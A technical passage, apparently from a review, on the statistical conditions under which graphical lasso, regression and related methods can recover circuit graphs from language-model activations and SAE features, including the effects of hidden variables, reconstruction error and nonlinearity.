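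The graphical lasso picks the matrix with the highest score, defined as the log-determinant minus both the trace term and the penalty. Heinävaara and colleagues analyse a version whose penalty includes the diagonal. As σ² shrinks, the true Θ's log-determinant grows only as the logarithm of 1/σ², while its penalty grows as 1/σ². The table shows the effect for two inputs and ten outputs, with exact covariances, λ = 0.1 and weights of a size typical of draws from a standard Gaussian. The identity matrix represents a graph with no edges.

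| σ | Log-determinant of the true matrix | Its penalty | Its score | Score of the identity matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7 | −19 | −33 |
| 0.1 | 46 | 669 | −635 | −23 |
| 0.01 | 92 | 66,900 | −66,800 | −23 |

The true matrix scores higher than the empty graph at σ = 1 but far lower at σ = 0.1, even though the relation between inputs and outputs is much clearer in the data at the smaller σ. A smaller λ helps, but λ has to shrink roughly in proportion to σ². Even then, the graphical lasso can add false edges if irrepresentability fails.

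Heinävaara and colleagues tested this with two inputs, ten outputs and 50 random matrices A for each setting. They tuned each penalised method to return the true number of edges, 21 out of 66 possible pairs, which nobody would know in practice. Random guessing would get about a third of those edges right. With σ at or below 0.1, the graphical lasso and CLIME did little better, with either 100 or 1,000 samples.

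Inverting the sample covariance matrix and keeping the largest entries, again up to the true number of edges, did much better. It worked well until σ reached about 2. The data therefore contained enough information to find the graph, but the penalty prevented the other methods from using it. The inversion was possible only because there were more samples (at least 100) than variables (12).

The failure was less severe for some shapes of graph. With more outputs, the graphical lasso stayed close to random guessing, but with more inputs, all the methods did better than random guessing. Heinävaara and colleagues also gave the graphical lasso exact covariances, which removes sampling error. The graphical lasso then found the right graph whenever irrepresentability held, but its accuracy fell rapidly when it failed.

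They then checked how often irrepresentability holds for more realistic covariances, using the activity of 20,252 genes in 1,215 breast-cancer samples. For random subsets of genes, they inverted the correlation matrix and set entries smaller than 0.1 to zero, which gave a known graph with realistic correlations. Irrepresentability essentially never held for subsets of 20 or more genes. When they simulated data from these graphs, the accuracy of the graphical lasso fell towards that of random guessing as the number of genes grew. However, these graphs were much denser than a circuit should be, with about 40% of the precision matrix entries non-zero.

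### Penalising partial correlations instead

Precision entries can grow without limit, but partial correlations always lie between −1 and 1. *Identifying Network Hubs with the Partial Correlation Graphical LASSO* (Bogdan, Chojecki and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version of the graphical lasso that penalises partial correlations. In the example with 21 edges, its penalty on the true graph would be at most 42λ, however small the noise.

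The change makes a large difference for hubs. Suppose several outputs each equal *w* times one shared input, plus independent noise of the same variance. Bogdan and colleagues' formula implies that the ordinary graphical lasso, applied in the original units, meets its irrepresentability condition only if *w* is between −1/2 and 1/2. The version with partial correlations meets its own condition for every *w*, as long as there are at least two outputs. Arenaza and colleagues compared the condition for their own partial-correlation estimator with irrepresentability on a graph where two variables each connect to the same 14 others, which is closer to the Heinävaara example. Their condition held over a wider range of edge strengths than irrepresentability on that graph, but over a narrower range on a star.

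Bogdan and colleagues also show how near-duplicates distort precision entries. In an earlier search for hub genes in prostate-cancer data, each gene's score was the sum of its squared off-diagonal precision entries. One of the top genes had a correlation of 0.999 with another gene and a score of 3,777,822. Without the near-duplicate, its score fell to 1,010. Two SAE features that are active on almost the same tokens could look like hubs for the same reason.

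Penalising partial correlations doesn't solve the problem of exact relations. If some combination of the variables has zero variance, adding ever larger multiples of that combination to the precision matrix increases the log-determinant without limit, while the trace term does not change and the penalty stays bounded. The basic version of the method then has no solution, though an extra penalty on the diagonal may restore one.

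### Exact recovery when the layers are known

If researchers know which variables are inputs and which are outputs, low noise helps. In the Heinävaara example, they can regress each output on the two inputs. With σ = 0.1 and 100 samples, the standard error of each estimated weight is about 0.01, while a typical weight is close to 1.

With no noise at all, the recovery is exact. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx + k, where k is a constant vector. The earlier formula for regression with a known order then becomes

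Cov(y, x) = W Cov(x),  so  W = Cov(y, x) Cov(x)⁻¹

The inputs can have any distribution and can be strongly correlated, as long as Cov(x) has an inverse. A neuron in GPT-2 small has 768 input weights and a constant, so the regression can find them from 769 texts by solving 769 linear equations, if the texts' activations vary in every direction.

The regression recovers part of the weight graph, which the researcher already has. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has about 2.4 million input weights, nearly all of them non-zero. The regression returns all of these weights for any set of texts on which Cov(x) is invertible, whether Python code or poetry, so it cannot identify the circuit behind one behaviour.

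The formula also applies only to a transformer's linear steps, such as the one from the normalised stream to the neurons' inputs. Across a nonlinear step, regression gives the best linear approximation for the chosen texts. That approximation does change with the texts, so it is more relevant to a particular behaviour, but it no longer describes the model exactly.

If Cov(x) is singular, even the linear step is not identifiable. Let N be any matrix for which N Cov(x) = 0. Then

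(W + N) Cov(x) = W Cov(x)

so W + N fits the data exactly as well as W. GPT-2 has an example in every layer. Its normalisation step subtracts the mean of the 768 entries, so, before a learned rescaling, they always sum to zero. Adding the same number to all 768 of the weights that multiply these entries would leave a neuron's input unchanged.

Other choices of variables leave much more freedom. The inputs to the 3,072 neurons of a layer are linear functions of the same 768 numbers, plus constants. If these inputs are the predictors, each set of weights can change in at least 2,304 independent directions without affecting the fit. Having too few texts also leaves such directions. With 768 predictors and 500 texts, there are at least 269.

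A sparsity assumption selects one of these solutions, but it may not be the one in the model. Suppose again that *c* = *a* + *b*, and that a later unit reads *a* and *b* with weights of 1 each. Reading only *c* with a weight of 1 gives the same output. The lasso selects this solution because its absolute weights sum to 1 instead of 2, so it returns one edge from *c* and misses both true edges. Changing *c* while holding *a* and *b* fixed would reveal the mistake, but more recordings of the same kind would not.

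### Theorems for models with exact relations

A few theorems do allow exact relations. Li and colleagues replace faithfulness with a weaker assumption about sparsity. They assume that the true graph and its Markov equivalents have fewer edges than any other graph whose implied independences hold in the data. In linear models, an exhaustive search with a suitable score then finds the true equivalence class, given unlimited data. They extend this result to nonlinear models under further conditions.

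The chain *x* → *y* → *z* with *y* = *f*(*x*) does not satisfy the assumption. This true graph has two edges, but so does *y* ← *x* → *z*. The second graph implies only that *y* and *z* are independent given *x*, which also holds in the data. The two graphs are not equivalent, and sparsity does not distinguish them.

Exhaustive search is also slow, so Li and colleagues developed a faster method, DGES, which searches exhaustively only around the exact relations. It first finds minimal sets of exactly related variables, such as height, weight and body mass index. The open-source version in causal-learn finds these sets from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, since an exact linear relation produces an eigenvalue of zero. The usual score includes the logarithm of the residual variance, which goes to minus infinity when the residual is zero, so Li and colleagues add a small constant to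 the variance.

The DGES theorem covers edges among the variables that still have noise, and edges between those variables and the exactly related ones. It doesn't cover edges within an exactly related set. It also requires a noisy variable to have few parents in any one set. For example, if *c* = *a* + *b*, a later noisy variable can have only one parent among the three. In a transformer, a complete residual-stream vector determines every later activation at the last position, so recording it leaves no noisy variables. Scale is another obstacle, since the larger of the paper's two real data sets had 32 variables.

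Yang and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for the data to determine all the weights in a class of linear models, except in coincidental cases that have probability zero. Each variable in these models is a linear combination of earlier variables and independent sources. Several variables can share a source, so some variables can be exact functions of others.

One condition is that any *k* possible parents of a variable must contain at least *k* different sources between them. Three possible parents built from only two sources would violate it, because their effects could not be told apart. Another condition is that a source that distinguishes one possible parent from the others must reach the variable only through that parent. Otherwise, one cannot separate the source's direct effect from its effect through the parent.

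These results need more than a covariance matrix. The method first has to separate the sources, for instance with independent component analysis, which requires non-Gaussian data. In Yang and colleagues' simulations with 5 to 10 variables, the method recovered models of this class more accurately than earlier algorithms, but its accuracy depended heavily on the separation step. Even with perfect separation, the direction of influence cannot be recovered when there are only two variables and one is an exact linear function of the other.

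Researchers can avoid many exact relations by recording only a small part of the model, since the unrecorded activations then act as noise. But this noise is not independent across variables, because one unrecorded activation can influence many recorded ones.

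## What do unmeasured variables do to the estimated graph?

Suppose an unrecorded activation *h* has variance 1, and *k* recorded units each equal *h* plus independent noise of variance 1. No recorded unit influences another, yet every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Partial correlations are smaller but still nonzero, because they adjust only for recorded units and not for *h*.

### A sparse matrix minus a low-rank matrix

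Let Σ be the covariance matrix of all the variables and Θ its inverse, and split both into blocks for the observed variables (O) and the hidden ones (H). Because ΘΣ = I,

Θ_OO Σ_OO + Θ_OH Σ_HO = I
Θ_HO Σ_OO + Θ_HH Σ_HO = 0

Solving the second equation for Σ_HO and substituting the result into the first gives

Σ_OO⁻¹ = Θ_OO − Θ_OH Θ_HH⁻¹ Θ_HO = S − L

The left-hand side is the precision matrix researchers can estimate. S contains the edges among the observed variables after adjusting for the hidden ones as well, so it may be sparse. L contains the effect of leaving out the hidden variables. Its rank (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most the number of hidden variables, but few of its entries are usually zero. The left-hand side can therefore be dense even when S is sparse.

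In the example, S is the identity matrix and every entry of L is 1/(k + 1), which makes every partial correlation 1/k.

| Units affected (k) | False edges | Correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

With two units, the single false edge is as strong as the real edge between *a* and *b* in the chain from the first section, and the two cannot be distinguished by their covariances. A network of 100 units has thousands of false edges, but all are weak.

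Increasing the hidden variable's weight on every unit equally hardly changes the partial correlations. If all 100 weights are 10 instead of 1, the correlations rise to 0.99, but the partial correlations rise only from 0.0100 to 0.0101, because *h* can now be estimated almost exactly from the other 98 units. Uneven weights have a much larger effect. If two of the 100 units have weight 10 and the rest have weight 1, the partial correlation between those two is 0.50.

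Knowing the order of the variables does not prevent false edges. If a later unit equals *h* plus noise, regressing it on the *k* earlier units gives each of them a false edge of weight 1/(k + 1). But a hidden variable creates no false edges if the recorded variables influence it and it does not influence them. In the earlier co-parent example, leaving out the shared child removes the false edge between its parents.

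### Estimating both parts at once

Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky (2012), in *Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization*, proposed estimating S and L together. Their method minimises

trace((S − L)Σ̂) − log det(S − L) + λ × (γ × (the sum of |Sᵢⱼ|) + trace(L))

where Σ̂ is the sample covariance matrix of the observed variables, S − L must be positive definite and L can have no negative eigenvalues. This is the graphical lasso with a second penalty. The trace of L is the sum of its eigenvalues, so penalising it sets many of them to zero, much as the lasso sets coefficients to zero. The problem is convex, so it has no misleading local minima.

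The data only determine the difference S − L, so the two parts must look different. Chandrasekaran and colleagues measure this with two quantities:

- μ is large when S contains a densely connected group of variables, which could pass for the effect of a hidden one. It is at most the largest number of non-zero entries in any row of S.
- ξ is large when the hidden variables act on only a few observed ones, which could pass for real edges. It ranges from about √(h/p), for *h* hidden and *p* observed variables, up to 1.

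If μξ is below 1/2, S and L are identifiable at least locally, meaning that no other pair close to them has the same difference. For a hidden variable with equal effects on *k* units, ξ is about 2/√k. For a long chain of observed variables, μ is about 3, so μξ is below 1/2 only if the hidden variable affects more than about 144 units. The theorem about the estimator requires μξ to be at most 1/54 in the best case, which raises that number to about 105,000. Like the 27 billion samples for the graphical lasso, this condition is sufficient but probably far from necessary.

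The theorem also requires a form of irrepresentability for both parts, and minimum magnitudes for the non-zero entries of S and the non-zero eigenvalues of L. With enough samples, the estimated S has the right edges and signs, and the estimated L has the right rank, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−p). Researchers can infer the number of hidden variables from the rank but can't identify them, because many different sets of hidden variables produce the same L. S still represents an undirected conditional-dependence graph, with edges between co-parents.

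With hidden variables, the number of samples must be at least of order *p*, compared with log *p* for the graphical lasso without them. Ren and Zhou (2012), in *Discussion*, point out that the weakest detectable edge is then of order √(p/n) instead of √(log p / n). For 16,384 features, detecting an equally weak edge would take about 1,700 times as many samples, ignoring constants. That would be prohibitive in genetics, but a language model can process that much text. The size of the problem is a bigger obstacle, since S and L would each have 134 million distinct entries.

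Researchers may not need exact separation. Wainwright (2012), in *Discussion*, suggests measuring how concentrated L is by its "spikiness". This is *p* times the largest entry of L, divided by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is 1 if all the entries are equal and *p* if only one is non-zero. For a hidden variable with equal effects on *k* of the *p* units, it is *p*/*k*. Wainwright expects that if L is only slightly spiky, researchers could estimate both parts with a correspondingly small error.

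### Deleting the weak edges

A simpler remedy is to estimate the precision matrix as usual and set its small entries to zero. Suppose S − L is known exactly, and no off-diagonal entry of L is larger than ℓ in absolute value. The entries of S − L are then at most ℓ in absolute value for pairs without a real edge and at least θ_min − ℓ for pairs with one, where θ_min is the smallest absolute value in S among the real edges. A threshold can separate the two groups whenever θ_min is more than 2ℓ, even if L does not have low rank. In the example with 100 units, the entries of S for real edges would have to exceed about 0.02 in absolute value.

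Ren and Zhou proved a version of this for CLIME with finite samples. *Thresholded Graphical Lasso Adjusts for Latent Variables* (Wang and Allen, 2021) extended the idea to the graphical lasso and neighbourhood selection. Its theorem for the thresholded graphical lasso assumes Gaussian data, bounded eigenvalues of S, and non-zero off-diagonal entries of S with magnitudes above a multiple of √(s log p / n), where *s* is the number of such entries. It also assumes that the hidden variables change each observed covariance by at most the order of √(log p / n). The method then finds every edge and its sign with probability approaching 1, without requiring the irrepresentability condition.

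The assumption about covariances rules out the example, however many units there are. The entries of L shrink as *k* grows, but *h* always adds 1 to every covariance. Ren and Zhou's theorem doesn't apply either, because it limits the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which is *k* + 1 in the example. Thresholding should still work there, since all the false entries are small, but these theorems only cover hidden variables that affect each unit weakly.

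The tolerance also shrinks as the sample grows, while the effect of the hidden variables stays the same. With 16,384 features and 10 million tokens, √(log p / n) is about 0.001. A researcher with that much data would have to choose the threshold based mostly on the likely size of L rather than on sampling error.

Wang and Allen describe their sample size, of order *s* log *p*, as an improvement on the order *p* of Chandrasekaran and colleagues. It is an improvement only for extremely sparse graphs, because *s* is at least *p* when every variable has an edge. Their simulations are better evidence for the method. With 30 observed and 20 hidden variables, thresholded estimators found the edges more accurately than the sparse-plus-low-rank method in nearly every setting, although each setting had at most five repetitions. In most of these comparisons, every method was given the true number of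 edges. Accuracy fell when there were more hidden variables, or when they had more or stronger links to the observed ones.

Wang and Allen also applied the methods to calcium-imaging recordings of 227 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, covering 115,735 time points while the mouse watched moving gratings. Most of the neurons that influence these 227 were not recorded. The true connections are unknown, so Wang and Allen measured the share of estimated edges that joined neurons tuned to the same grating angle, out of eight. Neuroscientists think such neurons are more likely to be connected. The share was 18% for the graphical lasso, 29% for the sparse-plus-low-rank method and 32% after thresholding. The thresholded graph also had the fewest edges, so its share may be higher than the sparse-plus-low-rank method's only because it kept fewer, stronger edges. Similarly tuned neurons may also share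 unrecorded inputs, which would raise the share without any direct connection.

### The rest of the residual stream

Unlike neuroscientists, who cannot record most of a brain, language model researchers can record every activation, so variables are hidden only when the regression leaves them out, usually to keep it small or interpretable. The remedies above work best when each hidden variable weakly affects many recorded units. The sparse-plus-low-rank method also requires that there be few hidden variables.

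One component of the residual stream looks like a hidden variable. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that one direction accounts for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions of the stream at a few token positions.

A few of the stream's coordinates carry most of this rank-one component, like the two units with weight 10 in the earlier example. Delisle and Tan found that 38 to 106 SAE features per model, about 1% of those in use, jointly reconstruct its direction. SAEs trained with different seeds use almost entirely different features for this, so any false edges among these features would also change with the seed.

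This variable is easy to measure. A researcher can add the direction to the regression as an extra predictor or, as Delisle and Tan did, remove it before training the SAE. Leaving out the first token is sometimes enough. In Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen 2.5 7B the share stayed at 99.7%.

Without massive activations, the residual stream's covariance is far from low-rank. *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 90% of the stream's dimensions are needed to account for 99% of its variance. The samples presumably contained few massive activations, since otherwise one direction would have dominated. In Llama 3.1 8B, 90% of the dimensions is about 3,700. If a researcher records the 14,336 neurons of one MLP layer and all these directions act as hidden variables,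 ξ is at least 0.5. The condition μξ < 1/2 then fails even if S has no edges.

### Other token positions

A regression at a single position also omits what attention brings in from earlier positions. This contribution has a lower rank than the full residual stream, but still a high one. Wang and colleagues found that about 60% of the dimensions hold 99% of the variance of attention outputs, or about 2,500 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B. A quarter of the dimensions were enough to recover 95% of the effect on the model's loss, compared with 86% for the residual stream. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* attributes the lower rank to overlap between the subspaces that different heads write to.

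These figures describe all the heads over general text, but the information that matters for one behaviour may be much more concentrated. In the quote-closing circuit from the first section, one attention head copies the type of quote mark to the closing position. If two recorded features at that position both depend on this signal, they share a hidden cause that may affect few other units, and a regression could join them with a strong false edge. Recording the positions that the head attends to would fix this, but each added position multiplies the number of candidate edges.

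### The SAE's reconstruction error

If the recorded variables are SAE features of the residual stream, the unrecorded part of the stream at that position is the SAE's reconstruction error, which is large. Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs left between 12% and 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the SAE explained 99.96% of the variance by the usual score but left 33% unexplained once the dominant direction was excluded. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that the variance left unexplained by the public Gemma Scope SAEs on its circuit-task prompts rose from 6% at layer 0 to 53% at layer 22.

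Suppose a later unit equals βz + γe, where *z* is a recorded feature, *e* is the error, and regressing *e* on *z* gives a coefficient δ. Regressing the unit on *z* alone then gives β + γδ, which produces a false edge whenever β is zero and γδ is nonzero. If the error were independent noise in the later unit, it would have little effect on the estimated graph.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that the error depends on the activations. They fitted a linear map from the original activation vector to the error vector for SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. On held-out tokens, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. Shi and colleagues caution that these figures are averages over coordinates, so they don't show that most of every error is predictable. Larger SAEs mostly failed on the same tokens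 as smaller ones, which also suggests that the errors are systematic.

Engels and colleagues then tried to predict the error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from the SAE outputs of the components that feed into it, but these explained at most about 10% of the error. The recorded upstream features are therefore a poor substitute for the missing part. Larger SAEs may not remove the missing part either, because in the middle layers the error that the linear map could not predict stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew.

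Training on a narrower set of texts helps more. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that SAEs trained only on clinical text left a smaller error than Gemma Scope SAEs, though a larger share of that error was nonlinear. Narrow training suits circuit inference, which usually concerns one kind of input.

The predictability of the error suggests that part of it lies in particular subspaces that the SAE fails to learn. Whether thresholding would work depends on how many later features each of those subspaces affects, which can't be determined from the error's size or predictability. According to Shi and colleagues, earlier work found that deleting the errors from the residual stream severely disrupted a model, while deleting those from attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

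Researchers who trace circuits on single prompts therefore keep the error as a separate node in the graph. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a "replacement score" for such graphs, which is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that never passes through an error node. The error vector is known exactly for every token, so a regression could likewise include it among the predictors. The features and the error together would then account for the whole stream at that position, but the error would add several thousand predictors that nobody can interpret.

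### Features the SAE missed

Some of the error comes from features the SAE has no room for. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE mixes part of such a feature into the learned features that correlate with it, because this reduces the average reconstruction error.

One experiment used two artificial features and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that could learn only one. When the features were independent, the SAE learned the more common one correctly. When the rarer feature could occur only alongside the common one, the learned direction also included the rarer feature, at about a quarter of the common one's strength. A stronger sparsity penalty did not help. When the two features occurred together less often than chance would predict, the learned direction included the rarer one with a negative sign.

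Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with between 128 and 65,536 features on Gemma 2 2B, then added 64 new features to each and continued training. If the old features had absorbed parts of the missing ones, their directions should shift along the new features' directions as the SAE separates them. This happened at every width, though much less in the wider SAEs.

A missed feature therefore probably affects mainly the features that often occur with it. If there are only two of these, they resemble the two-unit case in the table, with one strong false edge. A later unit that takes input only from the missed feature will appear to take input from the features that absorbed it. Yin and colleagues expect the lasso's penalty to filter out weak dependencies caused by omitted variables, but a false edge of this kind can be as strong as a real one. Wider SAEs should have fewer of these edges, although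 their features are less reproducible across seeds.

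## Do language-model activations meet the remaining conditions?

Besides independent noise and no hidden causes, the recovery theorems mostly assume that each unit has few inputs and depends on them linearly, that the data are close to Gaussian, and that there are many independent samples of variables that are not too strongly correlated. Language models violate several of these assumptions, but some of the violations do little harm or are easy to fix.

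### Nonlinear units

A neuron typically computes y = f(w·x), a weighted sum of its inputs followed by a nonlinear function. Linear regression is the wrong model for such a neuron, but it still finds the right connections when the inputs are Gaussian.

To see why, let x have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and write u for the weighted sum w·x. Split x into a part proportional to u and a remainder:

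x = (Σw / Var(u)) u + r

The remainder r is uncorrelated with u. For Gaussian variables, this makes r independent of u, and so of *y*. Multiplying both sides by *y* and averaging therefore removes r:

E[xy] = Σw × E[u f(u)] / Var(u)

For a Gaussian u, integration by parts gives E[u f(u)] = Var(u) E[f′(u)], a result known as Stein's lemma. The regression coefficients are β = Σ⁻¹ E[xy], so

β = E[f′(w·x)] w

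Every coefficient is the true weight multiplied by the same constant, the average slope of f. *L1-Regularized Least Squares for Support Recovery of High Dimensional Single Index Models* (Neykov, Liu and Cai, 2015) proves that the lasso also finds the right inputs if irrepresentability holds and this constant is not zero. The lasso needs on the order of s log(p − s) samples, as in the linear case.

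The nonlinearity does act as extra noise. *The generalized Lasso with non-linear observations* (Plan and Vershynin, 2015) showed that this noise is as large as the part of *y* that a straight line in u leaves unexplained. If a neuron sets negative values of u to zero and u has variance 1, the constant is 0.5 and a straight line explains 73% of the neuron's variance. If a bias makes the neuron active on only 1% of inputs, the constant falls to 0.01 and the line explains less than 5%. Estimating the weights with the same relative precision then takes about 55 times as many samples.

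The method fails completely when the average slope is zero. *Lifting high-dimensional nonlinear models with Gaussian regressors* (2017) points out that this happens for every even function, such as u². It also happens for the product x₁x₂ when x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean zero, because the product is then uncorrelated with both of them.

Transformers multiply activations together in at least two places. One is the gated MLP used in Llama models, whose formula appears in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025). Each neuron's activation is SiLU(g) × v, where g and v are two different weighted sums of the layer's input, and SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative values. If g and v are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, regression returns the weights of v multiplied by 0.21, with no contribution from the weights of g. It therefore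 misses every input that affects only g, unless v has a non-zero mean or is correlated with g.

The other place is attention, where a head multiplies the information at each position by an attention weight that also depends on the activations. In the quote-closing circuit, one neuron marks the position of the opening quote, and the head copies the quote type from a second neuron. If the first neuron responds equally strongly to both types, its activation is uncorrelated with the type the head copies. A regression would then miss the first neuron's edge, even though the circuit depends on that neuron.

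With non-Gaussian inputs, regression can also add false edges. The derivation needs the average of r to be zero at every value of u, which holds for Gaussian variables and a few similar families. Suppose two features are each active on half of all texts, independently, and a neuron outputs 1 only when both are active. A third feature is active on 90% of the texts where both are active and on no others, but does not influence the neuron. With exact covariances, regression gives the third feature a coefficient of 0.77 and the two real inputs only 0.15 each. An SAE feature for a combination of two concepts could behave like the third feature. *The Mismatch Principle* (2018) notes that the lasso is inconsistent for nonlinear units of this kind when the inputs are not Gaussian, so more data does not remove the error.

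### Rare features and extreme values

Kurtosis is one measure of how far SAE features are from Gaussian. It is the average fourth power of a variable's deviation from its mean, divided by its squared variance. A Gaussian variable has a kurtosis of 3, and an on-off feature that is active on 0.1% of tokens has a kurtosis of about 1,000. Features in the earlier Gemma example are active at roughly that rate on average. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies features active on more than 10% of tokens, but even at 10%, an on-off feature has a kurtosis of about 8.

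Liu and Han (2026) found in *ICA Lens* that activations in three language models are much less Gaussian along SAE directions than along random ones. Recording random directions would therefore give more Gaussian data, but those directions would be useless as circuit nodes.

Negative relationships between rare features are also hard to detect. If two features are each active on 0.1% of tokens and never active together, their correlation is only −0.001. Independent features this rare would be active together once in a million tokens on average, so it takes several million tokens to notice that two features never are. Bhalla and colleagues expect mutually exclusive features when an SAE divides a curved concept, such as the days of the week, into separate regions.

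On-off features are bounded, so they technically have light tails, but they still make the graphical lasso's sample-size bound much larger. The bound contains the factor (1 + 4σ²)², where σ² is 1 for a Gaussian variable and about 72 for a feature active on 0.1% of tokens. This difference makes the bound about 3,400 times larger. The bound already greatly overestimated the number of samples needed, so the real increase is probably smaller.

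The raw activations have a different problem, massive activations, which reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical size and appear in every model examined so far (*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, 2026). If two unrelated coordinates with variance 1 both jump to 1,000 on the same 0.1% of tokens, their correlation becomes 0.999.

Rescaling each activation vector to length 1 reduces the influence of such tokens. With a million activations per layer from GPT-2 small, Liu and Han's independent component analysis converged on 8 of the 12 layers after rescaling, compared with 2 before. Rescaling is also a reasonable choice for studying circuits, since a transformer normalises the stream before each layer. Outliers may also be avoidable. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model that did not develop the usual outliers when trained on a trillion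 tokens with a different optimiser.

### When does the precision matrix match a discrete graph?

For binary variables, a zero in the precision matrix no longer guarantees conditional independence, nor does conditional independence guarantee a zero. Loh and Wainwright (2012) proved in *Structure estimation for discrete graphical models* that if the graph is a tree, the precision matrix still has zeros wherever the graph has no edge. The same is true of some graphs with loops, such as those made of fully connected groups that join at single variables in a tree-like pattern.

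Other graphs need extra variables. Adjusting linearly for two binary variables can leave some of their joint influence behind, because that influence may depend on whether both are active at once. Including their product as a further variable removes what is left. Loh and Wainwright's general recipe has three steps:

1. Add edges to the graph until every loop of four or more variables has a shortcut across it.
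2. Find the sets of variables that separate one fully connected group from the next in the enlarged graph, and add the products of the variables within each set to the data.
3. Invert the covariance matrix of the original variables and the products. The entry for two original variables is zero whenever the enlarged graph has no edge between them.

Their smallest counterexample is a ring of four binary variables, each joined to the next. The ordinary precision matrix has no zeros, even though no edge joins variables 1 and 3 or variables 2 and 4. Adding the product x₁x₃ as an extra variable makes the entry for 2 and 4 zero, but not the entry for 1 and 3, because the recipe requires adding an edge between 1 and 3.

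In this example, the error is small. With the parameters Loh and Wainwright chose, the exact partial correlations are about 0.105 along the real edges and 0.003 along the false edges across the ring. Distinguishing the false edges from zero would take around 100,000 samples, and a threshold would easily remove them. But the theorem doesn't limit the size of the false entries in general, and circuits with many parallel paths have many loops.

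The recipe also requires knowing the graph to choose the products. For unknown graphs, Loh and Wainwright propose regressing each variable on the others and on the products of every set of up to *d* of them, where *d* is the largest number of neighbours. With 16,384 features, each regression would include about 134 million products even for *d* = 2. The theorems also assume that every combination of values can occur, which is false if a "jazz" feature is never active without a "music" feature.

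All of this concerns undirected graphs. For regression on earlier layers, non-Gaussian data matter mainly when the unit is also nonlinear.

### How many inputs does a unit have?

Nearly every weight in an ordinary transformer is non-zero, so the sparsity assumption can hold only in the weaker sense that few inputs matter for a particular task.

There is good evidence that few neurons matter for at least one simple task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". They kept the neurons with the largest estimated effects and froze all the others at their average activations. About 200 of the model's nearly 460,000 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of its preference for the right verb. The choice of variables mattered a great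 deal, since circuits made from the outputs of the MLP layers were about 100 times larger than circuits made from the neurons inside them.

Even if one of these neurons took input from all the others, it would have only 199 parents. With 460,000 candidate parents, Wainwright's threshold for the lasso with independent Gaussian predictors would then be about 5,400 samples, which are easy to collect.

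However, freezing neurons at their averages tests a different kind of sparsity from the one the lasso requires. Suppose a unit has 10 inputs with weight 1 and 10,000 with weight 0.03, all independent with variance 1. The small inputs supply 47% of the unit's variance. Freezing them leaves the unit's average unchanged, and Arora and colleagues' main score compares averages over test sentences. In recorded activations the small inputs vary, so the lasso must either treat them as noise or select thousands of them.

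The important neurons can also change from one input to the next. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task, using the 10% of neurons with the largest estimated effects. In a typical case, only about 4% of the neurons in an example's circuit appeared in the circuits of at least half of the examples. For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers, the figure was between 78% and 89%. A regression over many texts averages these circuits, so a connection that matters on one text in twenty may get a very small coefficient.

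The 4% figure probably overstates the problem, because ten per cent of the neurons is at least 20,000, far more than Arora and colleagues needed, and the ranking of neurons with tiny effects is likely to be unstable. The disagreement between two ways of estimating the effects is more serious. Of all the neurons in either method's circuit for a task, only 16% were in both, and it is hard to say how sparse the true circuit is without agreement on which neurons belong to it.

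Models trained with sparse weights are the favourable case. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that each neuron in these models has only a few dozen connections. For a neuron with 36 real inputs among 10,000 candidates, Wainwright's threshold is about 700 samples. But these models are inefficient to train and much smaller than leading language models.

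### How strongly are the variables correlated?

The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix show how the variance is spread over directions. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that in some models one or two directions account for 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers, while others need hundreds. Qwen2.5-1.5B is in the first group, and its activations reach about 8,000. In Llama-3-8B, the largest activations are 30 to 40.

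A matrix's condition number is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. If one direction holds 90% of the variance in a 4,096-dimensional stream and the rest is spread evenly, the condition number is about 37,000. Plan and Vershynin's sample-size bound can grow by up to this factor, though they note that the effect is sometimes much smaller. Removing the dominant direction would reduce the condition number to 1 in this idealised case, but not in a real model, where the remaining variance is also uneven.

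*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) computed how a small change to the early residual stream affects the final one in Llama 3.1 8B. The effective rank of this map, roughly the number of directions that carry most of its effect, was 6.7 out of 4,096, compared with about 436 for the last layer alone. Regressions between distant layers may therefore have to detect very weak effects for most directions. However, effective rank depends on squared effects, so a few strongly amplified directions can make it low even when thousands of others have modest effects.

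Two SAE features can be similar in their directions or in when they activate. The angle between their directions affects how well an SAE can read them. Barez and colleagues consider high coherence between directions probably unavoidable in language models, although recent work fine-tunes a model together with its SAE to keep the directions orthogonal. The correlation between the features' activations determines whether a regression can separate their effects, and the angle is a poor guide to this correlation. Bhalla and colleagues found that comparing directions was not enough to identify the features that jointly represent a curved concept, and that they also had to consider which features were active together.

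### Tokens from one text are not independent samples

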